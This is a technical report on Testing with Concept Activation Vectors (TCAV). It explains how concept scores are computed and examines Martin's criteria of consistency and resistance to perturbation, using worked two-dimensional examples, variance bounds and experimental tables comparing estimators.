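# Consistency and Resistance to Perturbation as Criteria for Concept-Based Explanations

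## How a set of examples becomes a concept score

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network's predictions depend on, using properties that people can name, such as "striped", "red" or "female". They belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly. A network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and outputs one number for each category, and none of its internal parts is labelled "striped". An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra therefore has to supply the concept, usually by collecting pictures that show stripes.

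Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV gives a score between 0 and 1 for a concept (a human-understandable property, defined by a set of examples that show it) and a class (a category the network predicts). For "striped" and "zebra", the score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small shift towards "striped" inside the network would raise the output for "zebra". The network needs no retraining, and the striped pictures can come from anywhere.

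The calculation starts with the analyst's choice of pictures, so another analyst who chooses different pictures of stripes may get a different score. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a master's dissertation at Cambridge, therefore proposed two criteria for a trustworthy score. It should change little when the analyst draws a new set of examples (consistency) or adds or removes concept examples (resistance to perturbation).

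### Activations and layers

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes on the resulting list. The numbers a layer produces for one input are called its activations. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities.

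An analyst can split such a network in two at any layer $l$. The first part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into the activations $f_l(x)$, and the second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. TCAV works entirely in the space of these layer-$l$ activations.

Martin used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. At mixed9, one of its last layers, the activations form an 8-by-8 grid with 2,048 values at each position, which TCAV flattens into a list of 131,072 numbers. At the early layer mixed1, the list has 352,800 numbers. Each picture's list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the layer encodes stripes in some form, the striped pictures should cluster in a different part of this space from randomly chosen pictures.

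### From pictures to a direction

The analyst starts with two sets of inputs, examples that show the concept and random examples for contrast. For the concept of stripes, Martin took 50 striped images from a texture database and 50 random images from ImageNet. A few of the random images may contain stripes, but he did not consider this a serious problem. In some cases, Kim and colleagues managed with 30 concept images from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer.

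A linear classifier then separates the two sets of points with a flat boundary. In 131,072 dimensions, this boundary is a hyperplane (the equivalent of a straight line in two dimensions), made up of the points $a$ for which $w \cdot a + b = 0$. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the side with the concept examples. Scaled to length 1, $w$ is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.

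There are three common ways to compute a concept activation vector (CAV). A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the concept examples and the random examples, so only the points nearest the boundary determine where it runs. By default, the original TCAV software fits an SVM with stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step approximation that involves chance. Logistic regression finds weights that turn a point's activations into a probability that the point is a concept example, and those weights are the CAV. The difference of means, also known as a pattern CAV, is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the random examples. It requires no search for a boundary, but it implies one halfway between the two means.

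Martin proposed the difference of means for TCAV because a single odd picture moves an average only slightly. The difference of means also takes little compute. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) could not compute SVM-based CAVs within their time limit for one network with very large layers, but their own faster estimator finished in time.

All of this assumes that a flat boundary suits the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give a counterexample in which tigers and zebras are the striped examples and lions and cows the plain ones. A network that tells the four animals apart need not put both striped species on the same side of one hyperplane, since nobody trained it to recognise stripes. The fitting procedures return a vector even then. The analyst can check it by testing the classifier on pictures held back from the fitting.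 Martin held back a third of each set and found that classifiers for colour concepts rarely exceeded 90% accuracy at any layer, while those for textures scored very high from the middle of the network on.

### From a direction to a score

The CAV is a direction, and the analyst now asks what happens to the class output when an input's activations move along it. For one input $x$ of class $k$, the sensitivity is

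$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The middle expression is the push itself: add a tiny amount of the CAV to the activations, see how much the logit rises, and divide by the size of the push. The right-hand expression gives the same number without any pushing. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is a list with one entry per activation, each entry being the rate at which the logit rises when that activation alone increases. Multiplying the list entry by entry with the CAV and adding up the products yields the sensitivity. (Crabbé and van der Schaar define it on the class probability instead of the logit. The two can differ in sign, because a push that raises the zebra logit may raise the logit of another class faster.)

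Martin also moved the activations of horse photographs far enough along the striped CAV that Inception v3 classified the photographs as zebras. When he did the same with a CAV for "sky", the model's answer became "ear", whatever picture he started from. TCAV uses only the slope at the original activations, where such a path begins.

The last step turns many sensitivities into one number. With $X_k$ for the set of class inputs, the TCAV score is

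$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\right],$$

where $|X_k|$ is the number of class inputs and the bold 1 stands for 1 if the sensitivity is positive and for 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the number of inputs with a positive sensitivity divided by the number of all class inputs. In one of Martin's runs at layer mixed9, 146 of 150 zebra photographs had a positive sensitivity to "striped", which makes 0.97 (the dissertation prints 0.98).

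A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every input towards the class, and a score near 0 means it pushes almost every input away. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) treats 0.5 as neutral, meaning the concept has no consistent effect. But any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues train many CAVs, typically 500, each against a new batch of random examples, and accept a concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

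### A worked example in two dimensions

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, so each picture is a point on a graph. Three striped pictures are at (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 6). Three random pictures are at (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The difference of means is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the CAV of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

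Each of five zebra photographs has its own gradient, because the second part of the network is nonlinear and its slope differs from point to point.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| C | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| E | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

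Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so photograph D, at 0.2, counts as much as photograph B, at 1.1. Kim and colleagues note that one could also build a score from the sizes.

Suppose a second analyst keeps the striped pictures and draws other random ones, whose mean is (1, 3). The difference of means is then (4, 3) and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). To compare the two CAVs one can use cosine similarity,

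$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. By that measure the analysts nearly agree. But the sensitivity of photograph D is now −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and the score drops to 0.6.

Cosine similarity can also be used to check what a CAV represents. Kim and colleagues took images they had not used to fit a CAV and sorted them by the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the CAV. When they sorted striped images by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

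### What the analyst chooses

The formulas leave five things open, and each can change the answer.

- The concept examples. "Striped" and "banded" are near-synonyms in English, but Martin's banded pictures showed a different sort of stripe from his striped ones. At mixed9, the layer where "striped" had reached 0.97 in the run described above, the banded CAV scored 0 for zebras.
- The random examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice is rather arbitrary and that the CAV can depend on it strongly. An analyst may also replace them with examples of rival concepts, say dotted and meshed textures. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, and many of their published scores rest on it. Such a score answers a narrower question, whether stripes matter more than dots and mesh do.
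- The layer. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, whereas the link between a racial concept and the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output.
- The classifier, meaning one of the three estimators together with its settings. Wenkmann and Garreau list several that affect how steady the CAV is, among them the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and any rescaling of the activations before the fit.
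- The class inputs. In the definition, $X_k$ contains every input with the label, but an analyst works with a sample. With Martin's 150 zebras, one photograph that changes sign moves the score by 1/150, or 0.007. With five it moves the score by 0.2.

### What the scores are for

The most obvious use is to check whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces TCAV with the question of whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's prediction of "doctor". Kim and colleagues ran such tests on two widely used image classifiers and found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had a "female" class. TCAV can also test for sensitive attributes in tabular data. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to a small network that predicts from census-style records whether a person earns more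 than $50,000, using women's and men's records as the concept examples. They were studying how stable the scores are, but an auditor could set up the same test.

CAVs can also measure how sensitive a model is to a misleading cue, such as a mark that happens to appear on most training images of one class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses them this way, with the cue as the concept.

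Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score for the mildest grade of disease, and the network did often rate mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

Martin suggested using the scores directly in training. A developer could add a term to the training objective to keep the "apron" scores for "man" and "woman" roughly equal.

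## What the two criteria require

Martin arrived at his two criteria by running the original TCAV code five times on each of several concept-class pairs. The network, the layers and the pool of 50 concept images stayed the same, but each run fitted the CAV to a random 34 of those images and a new set of random images. The scores varied widely, though he had expected them to be nearly equal. For "striped" and "zebra" at mixed9, one run gave 0.97, but a later series of 100 runs with the original type of estimator averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

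An analyst who runs the code once gets one of these numbers and cannot tell how much the next might differ. The five runs also do not show what caused the spread, because the 34 concept images, the random images, and the random steps in the default fitting procedure all changed each time.

### The criteria as claims about a function

Martin called the criteria first steps towards a robust TCAV process. A consistent process produces "only a small change in TCAV score" when the analyst trains CAVs for the same concept on different concept examples or different random examples. If the process is resistant to perturbations, the score also changes little when the analyst adds or removes concept examples.

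Symbols make the two easier to compare. For a fixed network, class and set of class inputs, write the score as

$$T(P, R;\, l, e),$$

where $P$ is the set of concept examples, $R$ the set of random examples, $l$ the layer and $e$ the estimator that turns the two sets into a CAV. Consistency is the claim that, for some small $\delta$,

$$\left| T(P, R;\, l, e) - T(P', R';\, l, e) \right| \le \delta,$$

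where $P'$ is another set of examples of the same concept and $R'$ another set of random examples. Resistance to perturbation is the claim that

$$\left| T(P, R;\, l, e) - T\big((P \setminus A) \cup B,\; R;\, l, e\big) \right| \le \delta,$$

where $A$ contains the concept examples that the analyst removes and $B$ those that the analyst adds.

For consistency, $P$ and $P'$ may share no pictures, whereas for resistance, part of $P$ and all of $R$ stay the same. Both comparisons keep the layer and the estimator fixed, so a concept can score high at one layer and 0 at the next without violating either criterion. Martin used the criteria to compare estimators by measuring how much $T$ varies for each choice of $e$. The criteria apply to a procedure, and an analyst who has only one score cannot tell whether the procedure that produced it meets them.

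Even in this form, "either" allows the analyst to change the concept examples alone, the random examples alone, or both, as in the five runs. The definition also sets no limit on the size of $A$ and $B$. In his tests, Martin removed between one and 30 of the 34 pictures, and when only four are left, the set looks more like a new, small sample than a perturbed version of the old one. The pictures he added did not show the concept, so $B$ represented an analyst's mistakes rather than more good examples. For the tests, he also widened the definition of a perturbation to adding or removing a point in either set, although he changed only the concept set.

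With the default estimator, $T$ is not strictly a function of its four arguments. Martin found that changing only the random seed could produce surprisingly different CAVs from the same classifier and examples. One can treat the seed as a fifth argument or use an estimator that does not need one, such as the difference of means.

### How small is a small change?

Martin did not give a value for $\delta$. He compared estimators by the spread of their scores and recommended the one with the smallest spread. His experiments therefore show which estimator is more consistent, but not how small the spread must be for an estimator to count as consistent. He also did not specify whether the limit should hold for every pair of draws, for most pairs, or on average. This choice affects whether an estimator meets the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.28, the typical difference between two independent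 runs is larger, about 0.28 × √2 = 0.40 (own calculation).

A sensible $\delta$ depends on what the analyst wants to know. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a practitioner who gets a score of 0.7 in one run, which suggests a positive effect, and 0.5 in another, which is neutral. A swing of the same size between 0.95 and 0.75 would not change the conclusion. An auditor who asks only whether "female" raises the output for "apron" can therefore accept a fairly large $\delta$, provided the scores stay well above 0.5. A developer who wants to know whether a change to the network lowered that score from 0.8 to 0.7 needs a $\delta$ far below 0.1.

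With 150 class inputs, one changed sign moves the score by about 0.007, so a $\delta$ smaller than that requires the score not to change at all.

### Four things that can be stable

TCAV computes a CAV, then a sensitivity for each input in the class, then a score. The analyst uses the score to reach a conclusion ("stripes matter for zebras") or a ranking ("stripes matter more than dots"). Any one of these results can stay the same when another changes.

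The two-dimensional example with five zebra photographs shows this. The table keeps the same striped pictures and gradients and adds another set of random pictures, whose mean of (2, 6) gives the CAV (1, 0).

| | CAV (0.6, 0.8) | CAV (0.8, 0.6) | CAV (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the random pictures | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 6) |
| Cosine similarity to (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity of photograph A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
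| Sensitivity of photograph B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity of photograph C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sensitivity of photograph D | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Sensitivity of photograph E | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score above 0.5? | yes | yes | yes |

As before, the small turn from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) lowers the score. The much larger turn from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), 53 degrees, leaves it unchanged. The sensitivities of photographs D and E swap signs, so their effects on the score cancel, and the sensitivity of C grows fivefold, which doesn't affect the score. An analyst who compared only the scores would call this perfect agreement. The score exceeds 0.5 for all three choices of random pictures, so a verdict based only on that threshold would be the same each time.

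Martin's two criteria apply to the score, but in his abstract he aims to make both the CAV and the score more resistant to perturbation, and in his removal tests he recorded the cosine similarity of the CAVs as well as the scores. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, which of the two should be stable depends on the use. People who use the CAV itself, for example to steer a model by adding the vector to its activations, need a stable direction, while people who rank concepts by importance need stable scores. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, more random examples made the CAVs more stable but not the scores, so a stable direction does not guarantee stable scores.

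A verdict can also be stable when the scores are not. Kim and colleagues wrote that the scores of a meaningful concept should "behave consistently across training runs", but their t-test concerns only the average score. It compares the average's distance from 0.5 with the distance that chance alone would produce. Suppose 500 runs give an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard error of the average is then 0.28/√500, or about 0.0125, so the average is four standard errors above 0.5 and easily passes the test. Yet if the scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of the individual runs fall below 0.5 (own calculations). The 500 runs also differ only in their random examples, so the test doesn't show what would happen with another set of concept examples, which Martin's consistency criterion covers.

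### Which examples, and whose training set?

Martin used "training examples" to mean the pictures that train the classifier behind the CAV, not the ones that trained the network. Even his random pictures came from ImageNet's 2012 validation set, a collection of 50,000 images separate from its training set.

The term is easy to misread because Wenkmann and Garreau define random examples as a uniform sample from "the training set", apparently the network's own. Only this sample changes from run to run. Retraining the network on other data would change the activations and gradients, and therefore the function $T$, which both criteria take as given.

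"Different examples" can mean a new draw from the same source or a draw from a new source. Martin's runs fit a narrow version of the first meaning, since he drew 34 pictures from the same 50 each time. Any two such draws share at least 18 pictures, and 23 on average (own calculation), so his scores tend to vary less than if he had collected 34 new pictures from the texture database each time.

On the wider reading, one analyst might take images of stripes from a texture database while another finds them with an image search engine. The two collections may differ in framing, lighting and the kind of stripe, such as striped fabric or striped animals. Resampling from either collection alone would not reveal these differences. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work that found low cosine similarity between CAVs learned for the same concept from different datasets.

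The wider reading also raises the question of when two sets show the same concept. If Martin's "banded" pictures count as pictures of stripes, their score of 0 for zebras is a severe failure of consistency, but if "banded" is a separate concept, the criterion does not apply. The analyst has to decide which is true before testing, because the formula assumes that $P$ and $P'$ show the same concept.

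### Other meanings of "consistent"

In statistics, an estimator is consistent if its result converges on a fixed value as the data grow. Wenkmann and Garreau use the word this way. They hold the concept examples fixed, let the number of random examples $m$ grow, and assume that there is a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$ with

$$\beta_m \xrightarrow{\;p\;} \beta_\infty \quad \text{as } m \to \infty,$$

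where $\beta_m$ is the CAV from $m$ random examples, before any rescaling to length 1. The arrow means that the chance of finding $\beta_m$ further from $\beta_\infty$ than any chosen tolerance shrinks to zero.

Martin's criterion concerns samples of the size an analyst has, say 50 pictures. An estimator can converge in the long run and still vary widely at 50. The limit also depends on the concept examples. For the difference of means, the average of the random examples converges on the average of the whole collection, so the CAV converges on the mean of these particular striped pictures minus that average. With other striped pictures, it would converge on another vector. Conversely, an estimator that ignored its data and always returned the same vector would meet Martin's criterion perfectly, but it would not converge on the right value unless that vector happened to be the right one.

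One could also increase the number of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau tried this and found that larger sets generally made the CAV more stable. They warn, though, that a large set can still represent the concept badly. Adding pictures from a poor source brings the analyst closer to what that source shows, which may differ from the intended concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau also report another sense of consistency, used in work on explanation methods, in which a method is consistent if it always gives the same explanation for the same input. Martin used a similar sense when he looked for a "consistent classifier", one whose fitting involves little or no chance. The difference of means is consistent in this sense because it always returns the same CAV for fixed example sets, but it can give a different score when the analyst samples new pictures.

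### How resistance limits inconsistency

The two criteria are mathematically linked. If no single concept example influences the score much, the score cannot vary much across new draws from the same source. The Efron-Stein inequality quantifies this relationship.

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be concept examples drawn independently from one source, with the random examples, the layer and the estimator held fixed. Let $Z$ be the resulting score, and $Z_i$ the score after the analyst replaces $X_i$ with a fresh draw from the same source. Then

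$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[(Z - Z_i)^2\right],$$

where the variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, is the square of the standard deviation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over draws. If replacing any one example moves the score by at most $c$, each of the $n$ terms is at most $c^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \le \frac{n c^2}{2}.$$

For Martin's 34 concept images and $c = 0.01$, the variance is at most 34 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.0017, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.041 (own calculation, like the other figures below). The 34 replacements could move the score by 0.34 if they all moved it in the same direction. The bound on the standard deviation is much lower because independent draws do not all move the score in the same direction.

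Kakade's *Bounded Differences, Rademacher Averages, and ℓ1 Regularization* gives a related bound for large deviations. Under the same condition, the probability that the score exceeds its average by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2 / (nc^2))$. With $n = 34$ and $c = 0.01$, the probability that the score is at least 0.1 above its average is below 0.3%.

Martin's criterion is about adding and removing examples, but a limit on how much a removal moves the score also gives the limit on replacements that the inequality requires. If two sets of 34 pictures differ in one picture, removing that picture from each leaves the same 33. If a removal never moves the score by more than $r$, the scores of the two sets differ by at most $2r$, so $c = 2r$. To get $c = 0.01$, every removal must move the score by no more than 0.005. With 150 class inputs, this means the score cannot move at all, since one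 changed sign moves it by 0.007.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $c$ grows. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, and with 34 examples the bound reaches 0.5 when $c$ is about 0.12, so it excludes nothing from that point on. The condition is also strict, because $c$ must hold for every set the source could supply. Martin removed each picture in turn from one set of 34, which gives evidence about that set only.

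Consistency also implies resistance, but more weakly. $Z$ and $Z_i$ come from sets that share all but one example, so they cannot be negatively correlated. The average of $(Z - Z_i)^2$ is therefore at most twice the variance. If the standard deviation over new concept draws is 0.041, the root-mean-square effect of one replacement is at most 0.058. A rare, unusual picture may still move the score much further, because this bound applies only to the average.

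The inequality limits how far scores from one source spread around their average. It does not extend to a new source, which may have a different average. Even if $c = 0.01$ held for every picture from both sources, replacing all 34 pictures one at a time could shift the score by as much as 0.34. If the analyst knows $c$ only for pictures from the texture database, the inequality gives no limit for pictures from a search engine.

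Nor does it cover the random examples, which the calculation holds fixed. Each set of random examples can have its own average score, and a method that is highly resistant to changes in the concept examples may still jump between these averages. To include them, the analyst needs another limit, $d$, on the effect of replacing one random example. With $m$ independently drawn random examples the bound becomes

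$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \le \frac{n c^2 + m d^2}{2}.$$

With 34 concept examples, 33 random examples, $c = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the limit on the standard deviation rises from 0.041 to 0.21. Martin's resistance criterion places no limit on $d$.

Wenkmann and Garreau apply the Efron-Stein inequality to the random examples, for a variant of TCAV that allows curved boundaries between the two sets. In their proof, replacing one of $m$ random examples moves the vector that defines the boundary by at most $2K/(\lambda m)$, where $K$ limits the size of the transformed activations and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation. Squaring this, summing over the $m$ examples and halving gives a variance of at most $2K^2/(\lambda^2 m)$ for the vector, so ten times as many random examples reduce the limit by a factor of ten. The limit does not carry over to the score, because even a small turn of the vector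 can change the sign of a sensitivity close to zero.

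## Drawing new examples from the same source

The simplest test of consistency is to draw the examples again from the same source, with everything else fixed, and take the standard deviation of the scores. Redrawing only the concept examples, or only the random ones, shows how much of the spread each set causes.

### Which set matters more

Martin ran this test on Inception v3 with the striped images and zebra photographs described earlier. He collected ten sets of 50 random images and split the examples into training and test images in ten ways. The split determined which 34 of the 50 striped images trained the CAV. Each estimator produced 100 scores, one for each combination of random set and split.

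Martin first compared four combinations of split and random set at mixed9. Changing the split had little effect on the score for "striped", but changing the random set altered it greatly. In the full experiment, scores from the same random set were also similar, while scores from different sets could be far apart. He concluded that the choice of random images was the main source of variance.

His design favours that conclusion, because a new random set replaces every random image while a new split keeps more than half of the striped ones. The distances Martin measured at mixed8 allow a rough correction for the difference-of-means CAV (own calculations throughout this paragraph). Striped images lay 75.3 from their mean on average and random images 107.5, so the variance of a single image is about 5,700 for stripes and 11,600 for random images. Dividing by the number of images gives each set's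 contribution to the variance of the CAV. The 33 random training images contribute about 350. The 34 striped images contribute about 53 if they are drawn from the same 50 each time, and about 167 if they are all new. Random images therefore account for about 87% of the variance in Martin's design. They would still account for about 68% if he had collected new striped images for each run, because random images differ more from one another than striped ones do.

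### Why some estimators vary less

Martin then changed the estimator in steps. The table gives the average of the 100 scores for "striped" and "zebra", with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Estimator | Random images per set | mixed6 | mixed9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM fitted by stochastic gradient descent | 50 | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Average of 100 such SVMs | 50 | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
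| Difference of means | 50 | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means | 500 | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

Averaging helps because stochastic gradient descent stops after a preset number of steps, or once progress slows, and the random seed affects where it stops. The errors of 100 SVMs with different seeds largely cancel when averaged. At mixed9, this cut the variance of the score from 0.081 to 0.028, about two-thirds (own calculation). With the default estimator, then, randomness in the fitting seems to have caused more of the variance at this layer than all the changes of images combined, and the random images became the main source only after averaging.

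Using the difference of means instead of an SVM removes some of the remaining variation. An SVM's boundary depends on the images nearest to it, which change with each new random set. In the difference of means, each of the 33 random training images has a weight of only 1/33.

Martin found that the means of sets of 500 random images lay much closer to the overall mean than the means of sets of 50. If the random images were the only source of variance, and the score varied in proportion to the CAV, the standard deviation at mixed9 would have fallen by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but it fell by a factor of only 2. Assuming the same proportionality, a standard deviation of about 0.034 would remain even with unlimited random images (own calculation). At mixed6 there was little left to gain, since 0.010 corresponds to one and a half of the 150 zebra photographs.

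The original TCAV code cuts every image set to the size of the smallest, so an analyst who wants to use 500 random images has to change it. The larger random set also makes the classifier's accuracy harder to interpret. With 50 concept images and 500 random ones, a classifier that labels every image "random" is right 91% of the time (own calculation).

Martin's random CAVs show how poor the default estimator was at mixed9. He trained ten SVMs to separate one set of random images from another, with no concept involved, and their zebra scores averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.322. The striped CAVs from the same estimator scored similarly, averaging 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.284. The difference of means with 500 random images gave a far steadier score, but that score, 0.56, was close to neutral. A single run at this layer had given 0.97, which was not typical of either estimator.

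### Other concepts and layers

In an appendix, Martin repeated the test for four concept-class pairs at five layers, with five random sets and five splits, giving 25 scores per estimator. He added logistic regression and an SVM fitted by a method without random steps. His results at mixed9 are below, again with standard deviations in brackets.

| Estimator | Striped, zebra | Dotted, zebra | Grassland, lion | Ocean, lion |
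|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM by gradient descent | 0.51 (0.310) | 0.16 (0.320) | 0.62 (0.210) | 0.17 (0.104) |
| Average of 100 SVMs | 0.51 (0.156) | 0.03 (0.029) | 0.47 (0.157) | 0.13 (0.057) |
| SVM without random steps | 0.52 (0.124) | 0.21 (0.161) | 0.81 (0.116) | 0.14 (0.068) |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 (0.102) | 0.01 (0.011) | 0.38 (0.120) | 0.10 (0.048) |
| Difference of means, 50 random | 0.58 (0.075) | 0.10 (0.040) | 0.84 (0.072) | 0.27 (0.101) |
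| Difference of means, 500 random | 0.55 (0.051) | 0.08 (0.026) | 0.82 (0.035) | 0.20 (0.050) |

The difference of means with 500 random images had the smallest standard deviation in 16 of the 20 combinations of pair and layer (own count). This comparison is uneven because Martin used 500 images with no other estimator. When every estimator used 50 random images, the difference of means still varied least in 15 of the 20 combinations, so its advantage does not depend on the larger set. How much logistic regression would vary with 500 images is unknown.

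Logistic regression's scores varied less for "dotted" at mixed9, but they averaged 0.01, and scores that close to 0 have little room to vary. Standard deviations are therefore easiest to compare between estimators with similar averages.

For "grassland" and "lion", logistic regression gave an average of 0.38, so grassland would count slightly against "lion", while the difference of means gave an average of 0.84 from the same images. Both standard deviations are small compared with the gap between these averages, so an analyst who tested only one estimator would find it fairly consistent and would not learn that the other leads to the opposite conclusion.

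At mixed10, the layer after mixed9, no estimator gave steady scores for grassland. Even the difference of means with 500 random images had a standard deviation of 0.258.

### How fast the CAV settles

Martin compared two sizes of random set. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how the CAV varies as the number of random examples, $m$, grows (they call it $N$). They measure the variability of a CAV by

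$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_m) = \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(\beta_m)_{jj},$$

where $\beta_m$ is again the unscaled CAV. The covariance matrix records how the entries of the CAV vary, singly and together, from one draw of random examples to the next. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace of the matrix. The trace is zero only if every draw gives the same CAV.

For CAVs of length 1, the variability equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity of two independently drawn CAVs (own calculation). A variability of 0.05 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.95. For CAVs of other lengths, the variability also depends on length, so doubling the length of every CAV quadruples the variability without changing their directions.

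The difference of means is the easiest case. The mean of the concept examples is fixed, so only the mean of the random examples varies, and the variance of an average of $m$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_m) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{m}.$$

Here $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the activations of a single random example, and tr is the trace. The formula is exact for every $m$.

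Logistic regression has no such formula, because the CAV is the solution of an optimisation problem. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights,

$$\sqrt{m}\,(\beta_m - \beta_\infty) \xrightarrow{\;D\;} \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

As $m$ grows, the distribution of the left-hand side approaches a multivariate normal with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the CAV and its limit $\beta_\infty$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the variability like $1/m$. The proof requires four assumptions.

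- Random examples surround the mean of the concept examples. In every direction from that mean, at least some minimum share of the random examples in the source lies beyond some minimum distance.
- The classifier's constant term, $\alpha$, adjusts to the growing imbalance. As random examples come to outnumber concept examples, the classifier has to treat "concept" as less likely from the start, and $e^{\alpha}$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/m$.
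- The CAV converges on a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
- Very large activations are rare enough. This holds if the activations have an upper limit or follow a bell curve.

To get from the bell curve to the variance, they also need a technical condition that keeps rare, extreme CAVs from dominating it.

The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the objective is zero at the best fit. Expanding this slope around $\beta_\infty$ gives an equation for the error $\beta_m - \beta_\infty$. The main term in this equation is an average over the $m$ random examples, which fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ by the central limit theorem. The concept examples, whose number stays fixed, add a term that vanishes as $m$ grows.

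Wenkmann and Garreau prove a corresponding result for SVMs. Experiments are needed to determine whether the $1/m$ rule already holds with 50 or 500 random images in a layer with 131,072 activations.

### Images, records, text and mixed models

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rule on four types of data. For images, they used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" with several classifiers, mainly ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. For tables, they used the income network described earlier. For text, they tested a sentiment classifier and a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on film reviews and lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For images and text together, they used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. CLIP has no output for the class "zebra", so they used the similarity between a zebra photograph and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

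They varied $m$ from 10 to 300. At each size they trained 50 CAVs, each on its own random draw from a pool that ranged in size from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts, and computed the variability. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

They report that variability declined roughly as $1/m$ for every type of data, model family and estimator. They fitted curves of the form $a/m + b$, where $b$ is the variability that more random examples do not remove. If variability declined exactly as $1/m$, $b$ would be zero. The table shows their curves for one layer of ResNet-50 and values calculated from them for this report.

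| Estimator | Fitted curve | Variability at $m = 50$ | Variability at $m = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/m + 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/m + 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/m + 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

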